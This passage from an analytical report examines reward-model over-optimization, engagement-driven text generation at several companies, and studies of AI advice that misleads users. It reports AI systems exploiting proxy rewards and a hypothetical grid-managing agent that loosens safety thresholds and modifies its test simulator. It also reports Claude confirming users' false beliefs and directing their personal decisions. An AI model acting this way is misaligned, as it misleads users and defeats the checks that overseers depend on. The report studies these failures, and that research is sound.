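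The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed more reliable as optimization increased. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it over-optimized by about the same amount.

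Ordinary noise in the proxy would produce waste, as in the table of normal distributions, but not a decline. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to patterns that hold among ordinary answers but break down among extreme ones. If the longer answers in the training data are usually better, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the generator then writes answers longer than any in the data. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. They examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly appeared to have light tails. Light-tailed error should not cause a decline if it is independent of value, so they suspect that the errors depend on value and that the drafts with the most inflated scores tend to be bad.

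*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The generator produced more and more apologies, which raised its scores, until training collapsed. A ranker using the same reward model could have promoted only apologies that people had already written.

These curves are weaker evidence for the argument from precedent than they may appear. The gold model represents the people who pick, so the experiments show predicted picks rising while actual picks fall, whereas in the refund example actual picks rise while value falls. A developer can detect the first problem by showing people the new drafts and counting picks, but this won't reveal the second, because the count goes up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to meet their needs, but the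 experiments leave this out.

### What later work confirms and revises

Later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula used for reinforcement learning to methods that, like Airbnb's, train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

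The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a generator that moves $K$ nats, and has $M$ comparisons to learn from, can gain at most

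$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have different causes. Moving $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even for a generator that knows exactly which responses are best. For best-of-N with a thousand drafts and $\sigma = 1$, that limit is 3.4, just above the 3.24 in the earlier table. The data set the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and a generator that knows nothing about the rest can do no better than the best relevant response among those.

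Developers should therefore let a generator move further only as their data grow. With ten times as many comparisons, they can justify another 2.3 nats, or roughly ten times as many drafts. Beyond that point, they have no information left to guide selection, and further optimization increasingly exploits the proxy's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A simple logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well, so the evidence is better for very slow growth than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences. Their model also treats generation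 as a choice among independent options, which is close to what a feed does with a catalogue. The model's success is further reason to doubt that generators select in a fundamentally different way.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from the reward model's mistakes among the highest-scoring responses. Putting the worst responses in the wrong order does little harm, because the generator soon stops producing them. A reward model can therefore have high accuracy over all pairs and still be seriously unreliable on the top responses.

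Developers can respond by limiting the number of drafts or by changing how they choose among them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that ordinary best-of-N eventually exploits the reward model's errors as N grows, and offers an alternative that allows for uncertainty in the scores and does not get worse with more drafts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes whether a reward model's top scores are unreliable from how many drafts it takes for this to do harm, and uses held-out examples to limit the number of drafts. This method needs examples with known outcomes, which may be hard to obtain for proposals whose results take years to appear.

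Collecting fresh preferences and retraining the reward model also helps, with diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $n$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln n$ to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. Retraining corrects the model's predictions of what people pick, so it cannot remove a bias in those picks.

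### The penalty for departing from the original model

When developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, they usually measure the distance by KL divergence. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $r$ the reward, the best possible generator produces each draft with probability proportional to $Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. For any two drafts, the odds are therefore

$$\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)} = \frac{Q(y_1)}{Q(y_2)} \, e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\lambda}$$

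In the refund example, let $y_1$ be the overconfident reply, with a score of 3.25, and $y_2$ the milder one, with a score of 2.25. Suppose the original model writes the milder reply a hundred times as often as the overconfident one. With $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the overconfident reply by 2.7, so it still appears only once for every 37 milder ones. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds by 148, so the overconfident reply becomes more common than the milder one.

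So a strong penalty can keep a generator from writing drafts that the original model rarely wrote. It offers much less protection against appeal that was already common, such as flattery the original model learned from human writing. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the original model is equally likely to produce two options, the reward alone determines which becomes more common. In that case, the overconfident reply would become the more common one at any setting of $\lambda$, and a stronger penalty would only reduce its lead.

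A small divergence does not guarantee a small change in what people experience either. Suppose the original model produces some draft once in a million times and training raises this to once in a hundred. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-N with two drafts, yet one user in a hundred now receives the draft. If the reward model wrongly gave it a score of 10,000, the average reward would rise by about 100 with no gain in value. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is always possible when rewards are heavy-tailed, however small the permitted divergence. They did not find such extremes in practice. When they searched for text that an open reward model would wrongly score highly, the best strings gained little reward and were so improbable that producing them even 1% of the time would have required a divergence of over 13 nats.

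The penalty also discourages improvements, because a reply with a much higher $B$ may be just as unusual for the original model as an overconfident one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma that a tight penalty keeps performance close to that of the original model, while a loose one allows the generator to exploit errors in the reward again.

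Experiments have given different results on whether the penalty does more than limit how far the model moves from the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, and the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. They warn that this could depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the path the model takes during training can affect the result. Its experiments periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, which in theory should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The predicted reward was similar to that with a weaker penalty, but the true reward was significantly higher.

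Another approach is to make the reward model cautious about unfamiliar drafts. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a penalty greatly improved training against an ordinary reward model, but that training against a cautious one worked better without it. This suggests that the penalty mainly compensates for poor predictions on unfamiliar text. Neither the penalty nor a cautious reward model would help much with falsely certain drafts that support agents reliably pick, because the reward model is correct to predict that agents will pick them.

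### A wider range of gains and losses

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens as the range of reachable outcomes becomes enormous. Their agent can bring about whichever attainable outcome scores highest on a fixed proxy, which the designer may have learned from people's choices. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a harmful change accepted.

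They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about what people value, and that this minimum grows as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one situation out of a million, the designer has to identify safe outcomes for about a million situations. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes, but the researchers argue that this would not help enough. Today's reward models do generalize to some extent, since Aouad and colleagues' models improved answers to prompts the models had never seen. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of the risk than about how soon it becomes serious.

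Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimization does better than no optimization, however little information the designer can provide. This matches the shape of the over-optimization curves, which rise before they fall.

Composing should therefore widen both the possible gain and the possible loss. In the refund example, if the catalogue's reply has quality $B_c$ and appeal $a_c$, and the generator's has $B_g$ and $a_g$, composing changes the value by

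$$(B_g - B_c) - (a_g^2 - a_c^2)$$

The net effect is positive only if the improvement in quality outweighs the harm from the additional appeal. Stronger selection can increase both, so it does not determine which is larger.

Composing a new option should help most where the catalogue is poor, as when a programmer needs code for an unusual system and no existing code fits. It is most likely to do harm where good options already exist and the picker struggles to tell a better option from one that only seems better. A standard refund policy needs no new wording, so if users pick a generated version more often, it probably either says the same thing more appealingly or says something less accurate. The danger grows if the generator can also adapt its appeal to the users most susceptible to it.

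The balance may shift during training. Early on, a generator can often raise its score by fixing obvious faults, so picks and value improve together. Once it has fixed most of them, more of any further increase has to come from appeal. So if value rises in the first months of training on picks, a developer can't assume it will keep rising, even if picks do.

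## Who writes the options, and how fast they adapt to picks

In the refund example, the catalogue protected the support agent because it contained no very overconfident replies. Feeds offer less protection, because people keep adding to the catalogue and notice what the ranker promotes. Musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules, and film-makers have made low-budget films for the specific audiences that personalized recommendations can reach (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022, *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*). If creators eventually supply whatever kind of appeal gets items picked, a feed could end up offering much the same options as a generator.

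### A contest between creators

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this adaptation as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality, $B$, and how many tricks, $a$, to put into it. A trick is something like a misleading thumbnail or an insult, which attracts engagement but makes the item worse for the user. In the simplest version of the model,

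$$\text{engagement} = B + a, \qquad \text{value} = u_0 + B - \frac{a}{t}, \qquad \text{cost} = B + \gamma a$$

Here $u_0$ is the value of an item that took no effort, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) is the cost of a trick compared with the same amount of quality. The creators make their items without knowing what the others will do. The platform then shows the user the most engaging item whose value is at least zero, since the user would reject anything lower. The creator of that item earns 1. All creators bear their own costs, whether or not the platform shows their work.

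Suppose there are two creators, $u_0 = t = 1$, and tricks cost nothing. A creator can add tricks to an item of zero quality up to $a = 1$, where the item is worth nothing to the user and any more would drive the user away. Each unit of quality makes room for one more trick, so an item of quality $B$ contains $1 + B$ tricks. If one creator always chose the same quality, the other could win every time by going slightly higher. At equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, each therefore chooses a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An item of quality $B$ then wins with probability $B$, so its expected reward equals its cost.

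The model's formulas give these averages for the item the user sees:

| How the platform chooses | Tricks | Quality | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| By engagement, tricks free | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half as costly as quality | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By engagement, tricks free and quality at half the cost | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

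When tricks take creators no effort, engagement ranking gives the user items of the same quality as quality ranking does, but the tricks cancel out all of the items' value. Random choice gives creators no reason to use tricks, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that it is always better for the user than engagement ranking if users are equally tolerant of tricks and an item made without effort has some value. If users differ in tolerance, engagement ranking is sometimes better than random choice.

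When tricks take more effort, creators put less effort into quality because they still need tricks to compete. In the example, quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. The paper concludes that platforms might improve quality by publishing how they rank, because creators would then waste less effort on working out what ranks well. But the user in the example is slightly better off when tricks take more effort, despite the lower quality, so following this advice could leave users worse off.

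A generator probably also reduces the effort needed to produce quality. In the last row, halving that effort doubles the quality the user sees, but creators add enough tricks that the user still gains nothing. In this model, making writing easier does not by itself help users who choose from a feed ranked by engagement.

This is a serious objection to the distinction between choosing and composing. Once creators have adapted, the catalogue no longer limits how appealing the options can be, and the only remaining limit is the point at which users leave. A generator can reach the same point without any rivals, because training compares each draft with others it could have written.

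The evidence for the model is limited, however. It predicts that items with more tricks will also have higher quality, and Immorlica and colleagues tested this with survey data that Milli and colleagues collected on Twitter. They used the tweet author's anger to measure tricks and the number of likes to measure quality. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a form of engagement, so angry tweets might get more of them without being better. The model also assumes that users know what an item is worth before they consume it. If tricks can hide an item's true value, creators could push that value below zero.

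### Writing for one reader or for many

Human creators usually make one item for a whole audience, which limits how closely they can fit it to any one person. Jagadeesan and colleagues model this by describing each item as a list of numbers, one for each attribute, such as how much comedy or news it contains. Each user has a list of tastes for the same attributes. An item's value to a user is calculated by multiplying each attribute by the matching taste and adding the results, and the platform shows each user the item with the highest value to them. A creator earns 1 for each user they reach, and an item $p$ costs $\lVert p \rVert^{\beta}$ to make, where $\lVert p \rVert$ is the length of the list as a vector and $\beta$ sets how steeply costs rise.

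Suppose one user wants only comedy and another wants only news. An item with one unit of comedy costs 1. An item with one unit of each has length $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}$. If $\beta$ is 2, serving both users with one item costs 2, the same as making two separate items. When $\beta$ is below 2, all creators can settle on the same general mix. When it is above 2, they specialize, though a limited number of creators will spread out over a range of mixtures rather than split into comedy-only and news-only groups.

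A generator can avoid this compromise by writing a different version for each reader. Clickbait that would put off half of a creator's audience could go only to the half that responds to it. But a developer first has to learn who responds to what, and one person makes few picks. A standard statistical test needs roughly 120,000 views of each version to tell a click rate of 3.3% from one of 3.1%. A developer therefore has to predict an individual's response from what similar people have picked, as a feed does.

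### What slows and restrains a writer

Boutilier and colleagues imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could get any creator to make whatever it proposed. Real platforms cannot do this, they explain, because creators have their own skills, interests, costs and attitudes to risk. Creators also know less than the platform does, since each deals with only a small fraction of its users. A company that trains its own generator comes much closer to omnipotence, because it can combine what it learns from everyone's picks and the generator has no career or interests that would lead it to write something else.

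The difference in speed is largest when a company can test many versions at once. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in which a language model wrote several titles for each of a million items. For two weeks, the platform showed shoppers these titles and the human-written ones with equal probability. The more titles the model wrote for an item, the more likely at least one was to get a higher click rate than the human-written title. But the average machine-written title did worse as the number grew, because the model repeated itself or wrote poor titles more often.

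Writing titles was no longer the slowest step, because most items received too few views to show which title was better. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on comparisons from items with at most 100 views, it picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, barely better than chance. Training on items with over 500 views raised this to 57.6%. An early version was trained on 50,000 comparisons without allowing for the noise from low view counts, and its titles beat human ones in only 42.1% of contests.

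The researchers then had the model imitate the styles of proven titles, which gave them better and more varied candidates. They also gave more weight to comparisons with a large difference in clicks and to those that had the same result when the test was repeated. The resulting system has raised the click rate by 1.11% over human-written titles since late 2024. A machine can write almost unlimited variants, but testing them still takes time because people have to respond. Airbnb retrains its reply generator weekly, and some coding tools update even more often.

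A human journalist may also refuse to write a misleading headline because it would damage their reputation, because they dislike it, or because they would rather put the effort into the article. These restraints are weaker across a market than in any one person, because if a ranker rewards misleading headlines, scrupulous writers lose readers to less scrupulous ones. The feed then becomes more misleading even if nobody changes their standards. This takes time, though, because the less scrupulous writers have to notice the opportunity and build an audience.

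Developers have to supply a generator's restraints through its instructions, a training penalty or a check on its output. They can apply these restraints to every draft at once, whereas a platform can't make all its creators more scrupulous at once. Developers can also immediately remove any restraint that reduces engagement.

### Choosing the most engaging draft

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, tried this in 2023 with the subject lines of its notification emails. Each email contained one neighbour's post, and the usual subject line was the post's first few words. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a post that began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get…". ChatGPT turned this into "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which was more informative but drew only 56% as many clicks. The researchers thought it looked like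 marketing.

They then told ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post and to keep the neighbour's own wording. This also reduced the risk that it would invent something. Finally, they trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons of click rates and had it choose between ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words. Compared with always using the opening words, the number of visits to Nextdoor changed as follows:

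| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing freely | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, extracting from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model's choice of extract or opening words | +1% |

Weekly active users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1% with the reward model. Selection was very weak, since there were only two options and the reward model identified the winner 67% of the time. Choosing among up to five ChatGPT lines brought no clear further gain, though a technical difference in that test may have hidden one. The researchers also tried training a small language model to write lines that users preferred, but left it out of the live tests because most of its output matched the post's opening words exactly.

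The Nextdoor results are good evidence that letting a system write freely does not automatically make text more engaging. Instructing it to keep the neighbour's words brought more visits. The system did not adapt to individuals. It processed each post once and used the chosen line in about 600 emails on average. Staff compared the reward model's predictions with new clicks every day and retrained the model if its accuracy fell by more than 10%.

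Chai, a company whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, used a similar method to keep conversations going. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on user behavior. One version counted a reply as good if the user answered it, and another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The app used best-of-N to choose each reply.

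Selection raised mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session, by up to 70% over the same chatbot without a reward model. In a separate test on groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention rose by more than 30%. Chai measures retention as the share of users still chatting a given number of days after their first conversation, and usually tries to improve the day-30 figure. The gain in conversation length grew steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data and had not levelled off at 24 million examples, where it was about 50%.

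That 50% came from choosing among four drafts per reply. This moves each reply at most 0.64 nats from the original model, by the best-of-N formula. Selection this mild can still have a large effect over a conversation, because it applies to every reply and each reply affects whether the conversation continues.

Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy. But in the two-selves model, longer visits can also come from moreishness. The rise in retention is better evidence that users benefited, but retention could have risen even if each visit became less valuable.

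### When the writer itself learns from clicks

Nextdoor and Chai left the model that wrote their live drafts unchanged and selected from its output. Meta trained the model itself, AdLlama, which powers its tool for rewriting ads. Jiang and colleagues built the reward model from about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their main text. Each version had at least 2,000 views, so each comparison reflected the behaviour of thousands of people. The reward model still predicted the winner of new pairs only 57% of the time.

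The model over-optimized even this weak signal, and after a certain point in training its ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose an earlier version by checking it against a second reward model and a small number of human judgements. Without the length penalty, the ads also tended to be too long.

They then ran a ten-week experiment in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Some received AdLlama, and the others received a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%.

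Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but no more ads overall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions better. The click rate covers all of an advertiser's new ads, including any text they wrote themselves, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to test. The comparison was with another language model, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

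None of these click gains shows whether readers were better off. A click on an ad may lead someone to a useful product or waste their time. At Nextdoor, the reward model correctly predicted that neighbours would prefer "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car…" to a greeting. The longer line tells readers what the post is about, but it is also sensational, so the clicks don't show whether people found it useful or just enticing. Even for measuring advertisers' success, Meta would have preferred purchases to clicks, but purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal.

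### One person picks and another lives with the result

In AdLlama, one person chooses among the options and another clicks, while a feed's user does both. The advertiser selects up to five versions of an ad to run, but the reward is based on readers' clicks. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that the reward ignores the advertiser's selection, and they suggest that a later version could weight each ad's click rate by the chance that an advertiser would select it.

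That change would help advertisers more than readers. Advertisers have good reason to reject text that embarrasses them or attracts people who will never buy, but much less reason to reject text that talks readers into buying something they will regret. Selection by advertisers therefore protects readers only where advertisers and readers have the same interests.

This problem is separate from the picker's weakness for appeal. Suppose an option is worth $v_1$ to the person who picks and $v_2$ to someone else. The pick still depends only on $v_1$ and appeal. Even with $k = 0$, training on these picks raises $v_1$ regardless of $v_2$, unless the picker cares about the other person. For example, a support agent might choose between a reply that settles a guest's problem, worth 1 to the agent and 3 to the guest, and one that merely closes the case, worth 2 to the agent and 0 to the guest. An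 agent who judges both replies accurately but considers only their own interests usually picks the second. A generator that learns from such picks will write more replies like it.

The systems differ in how far they separate these roles. With Chai's chatbots, the person who continues the conversation also spends their own time on it. At Nextdoor, readers' clicks decide which subject line wins, but the line presents another neighbour's words, perhaps about a painful event, and that neighbour has no say in the choice. At Airbnb, the agent picks the answer and the guest bears the consequences. Feeds have the same problem, since a post that insults someone can get clicks from everyone except that person.

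### A faster version of an existing process

The catalogue distinction is weaker in the creator models than the refund example suggested. Creators and generators both adapt to what gets picked, and creators as a group can add appeal as well as select for it. Generators should adapt faster, because each new variant is so easy to produce and one model can learn from everyone's responses. They should also be able to tailor options more closely to each reader, though Nextdoor did not attempt this.

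The experiments so far fit this account. AdLlama's reward model learned only from ads that people had written, Alibaba's model imitated successful titles, and Nextdoor's best lines came from neighbours' own posts. In each case, the system mostly found and repeated appeal that human writers had already produced. But these experiments are a weak test, because the developers deliberately kept their generators close to human writing. A generator that learned repeatedly from responses to its own ads would have more chance to find a kind of appeal that no person had tried.

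Unless that happens, the prediction is that composing by machine will speed up and personalize a process that feeds already have, rather than create a new one. The speed still matters because it affects how long users, journalists and regulators have to notice and respond. If creators take years to learn which tricks work, there are years to respond, but a generator that learns the same tricks in a few weeks leaves much less time.

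## Consuming an item and acting on a proposal

People can respond to a new trick only if they notice that it misled them, and whether they notice depends on what they do with the option they picked. Someone who clicks on a dull video knows within a minute that it is dull, but a person who accepts a draft email finds out how good it was after sending it, if at all.

To make the difference precise, split the value of an option into two parts:

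$$v = e + o$$

Here $e$ is the value of watching or reading it, and $o$ is the value of everything that happens because the person then acts on it. For a comedy clip, nearly all the value is in $e$. For a draft reply about a refund, nearly all of it is in $o$, since nobody reads such drafts for pleasure. The person who picks doesn't know $o$ and has to rely on a forecast, $\hat o$. When $e$ is negligible, the forecast is the score behind the pick, so apart from random error

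$$k\,a = \hat o - o$$

A proposal's appeal, then, is whatever makes the forecast too optimistic. The picker's main evidence is often the proposal's text, so the system that benefits from a high forecast also writes much of the evidence for it.

A click on a thumbnail is a forecast too, but watch time and saves come from people who have seen at least part of the video. A platform that ranks by them therefore has information about viewers' experience as well as their expectations. A developer who counts an accepted draft as a pick is recording a choice made before the draft has had any effect. Research ideas are an extreme case. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls an idea's value "only weakly observable at the moment it is proposed", because it depends on experiments that nobody has run.

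### What people can learn by acting

A person who accepts a proposal that fails can learn to pick differently, which lowers $k$. The support agent usually picks the smoother, less accurate reply over the correct one if $k$ is above 0.5. Suppose the agent starts at $k = 1$, and $k$ falls by 10% each time the agent learns that a smooth reply has backfired. After seven such failures, $k$ is 0.48 and the agent usually picks the correct reply. If the agent hears about only one failure in ten, the same change takes about seventy failures, and if the agent hears about none, $k$ stays at 1.

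The agent is more likely to hear about some mistakes than others. If a reply promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, the guest will probably write again to ask where the money is. If a reply wrongly tells the guest that no refund is due, the guest may believe it and give up. The case then closes, and the agent's record looks the same as after a correct refusal. A failure is visible if the person who picked the proposal finds out that it was bad, and invisible otherwise.

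When people learn from visible failures, the failures often harm someone else. Seven guests are misled before the support agent improves. Some actions are also too rare or too damaging to learn from in this way. Someone who sends an AI-drafted message ending a relationship may be unable to take it back, and is unlikely to send enough such messages to become a good judge of the drafts. People therefore probably learn most from small decisions they make often.

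### How people rate advice that misleads them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. The paper came out in January 2026 and was in that year's programme at ICML, a machine learning conference.

They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of organized surveillance. In others, it called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote every message in a courtship and said how many hours to wait before sending each one. A Claude model graded each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

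Severe potential for distortion was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Of the 563,612 interactions that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8% received a thumbs-up. The share was higher for each of the three types of conversation with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions.

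The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings fell well below the baseline when users had apparently acted on Claude's guidance or adopted one of its value judgements, but stayed above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief.

The classification rules produce part of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that acting on bad advice reveals the advice to be bad. A conversation counted as a case of distorted action only if the user had done something because of Claude and had also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action wasn't really their own. The rule for value judgements was similar. Users who have just complained about acting on Claude's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, and users who acted on its advice and remained content are excluded. Anthropic's public summary reports that users tend to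 rate these exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them, but it doesn't mention that the rules required regret.

The rule for false beliefs did not require regret, and the cases include people who sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation, yet most of these users went on believing. The study therefore mainly compares people who recognized a mistake with people who had not, whether or not they had acted.

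The conversations suggest why. Users who thought they were under surveillance treated glitches and coincidences as evidence, and each confirmation from Claude as proof. Someone reasoning this way can interpret a friend's withdrawal as another sign of the conspiracy. In most conversations that could distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, while in those that could distort actions, it more often stayed steady. So a false belief may do worse than leave $k$ unchanged, because each apparent confirmation can make the person trust the next reply more.

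### How far the ratings can be trusted

The data are observational, and people who press a rating button may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings of alternative replies, so they can't say whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer just as much. A developer needs to know this to predict the effect of training on these ratings.

The choice of baseline may exaggerate the difference. Positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with distorting potential became more common over roughly the same period. If more of these conversations come from months when users rated everything more generously, they will look better liked than an average over all months. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so topic differences are unlikely to explain it, but timing could still contribute.

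The study also misses most regret, because it counts regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it there. In the sample of 1.5 million, the classifier found no case of a regretted value judgement, so the low rating for that group may rest on few conversations. When a user does return to complain, the thumbs-down may be given to Claude's latest reply, several messages after the draft that caused the harm. A developer who trained on ratings of individual replies could penalize the apology and leave the bad draft with its original approval.

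A separate experiment tested whether a reward model would favour distorting replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, such as questions asking Claude what to do about a personal decision. They drew 32 replies to each prompt and applied best-of-N selection, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change the share of distorting replies.

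Raw ratings would suggest that selection should make distortion more common, so this result is somewhat reassuring. But the reward model was trained on more than thumbs-up ratings, and it gave no real protection either. The labels were also unreliable, since some replies with identical advice received different labels only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Research ideas before and after the work

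A weak research idea should be easier to recognize once someone has tried it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. The ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper.

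Expert reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Earlier reviewers had already scored the bare proposals on similar forms, so it is possible to compare what experts expected with what they thought of the finished work. All scores are out of 10:

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
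| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Expected effectiveness is a forecast of the outcome, so the fall in that score is a rough measure of $\hat o - o$. The score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ones. Random misjudgements should largely cancel out over 24 ideas, and a stricter second panel would have marked down the human ideas as well. Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers followed the idea. Something about the AI proposals seems to have led experts to expect too much.

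Whether the AI ideas were worse is much less certain. After execution, they scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. Some were significant when each review was counted separately, but each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about the ideas.

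The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Without results, many reviewers assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The proposed experiments also sounded better than the ones carried out. In one AI proposal, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge a model's output, which a reviewer praised as a potentially major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, while none of the human ideas did. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six, and the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones.

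Nobody had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these reviewers' scores, so the study shows a gap in the reviewers' judgement, not that training on picks creates one. It does suggest what such training would reward. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores before and after execution. If the correlation were 0.2, choosing the most promising of ten ideas would improve the average outcome by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for a perfect forecaster, so most of the possible gain would be wasted. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, and selecting on a forecast like that would cause divergence. But 24 ideas are too few to be confident that the relationship is negative.

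The study also shows how expensive it can be to find out that an idea fails. The researchers earned \$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus, or about \$2,700 per idea on average, before computing costs. The reviewers who first scored a proposal did not have to spend 100 hours on it, and if they never see the results, they have no reason to become more sceptical of the next appealing idea.

### What later studies add

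Current models may have much better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but judging a proposal from its text still seems difficult. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) assembled 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. In a blind comparison of the texts alone, the judge preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been real improvements. Still, the researchers had revised their versions in response to evidence, and in over a third of the pairs this gave those versions no advantage in the comparison.

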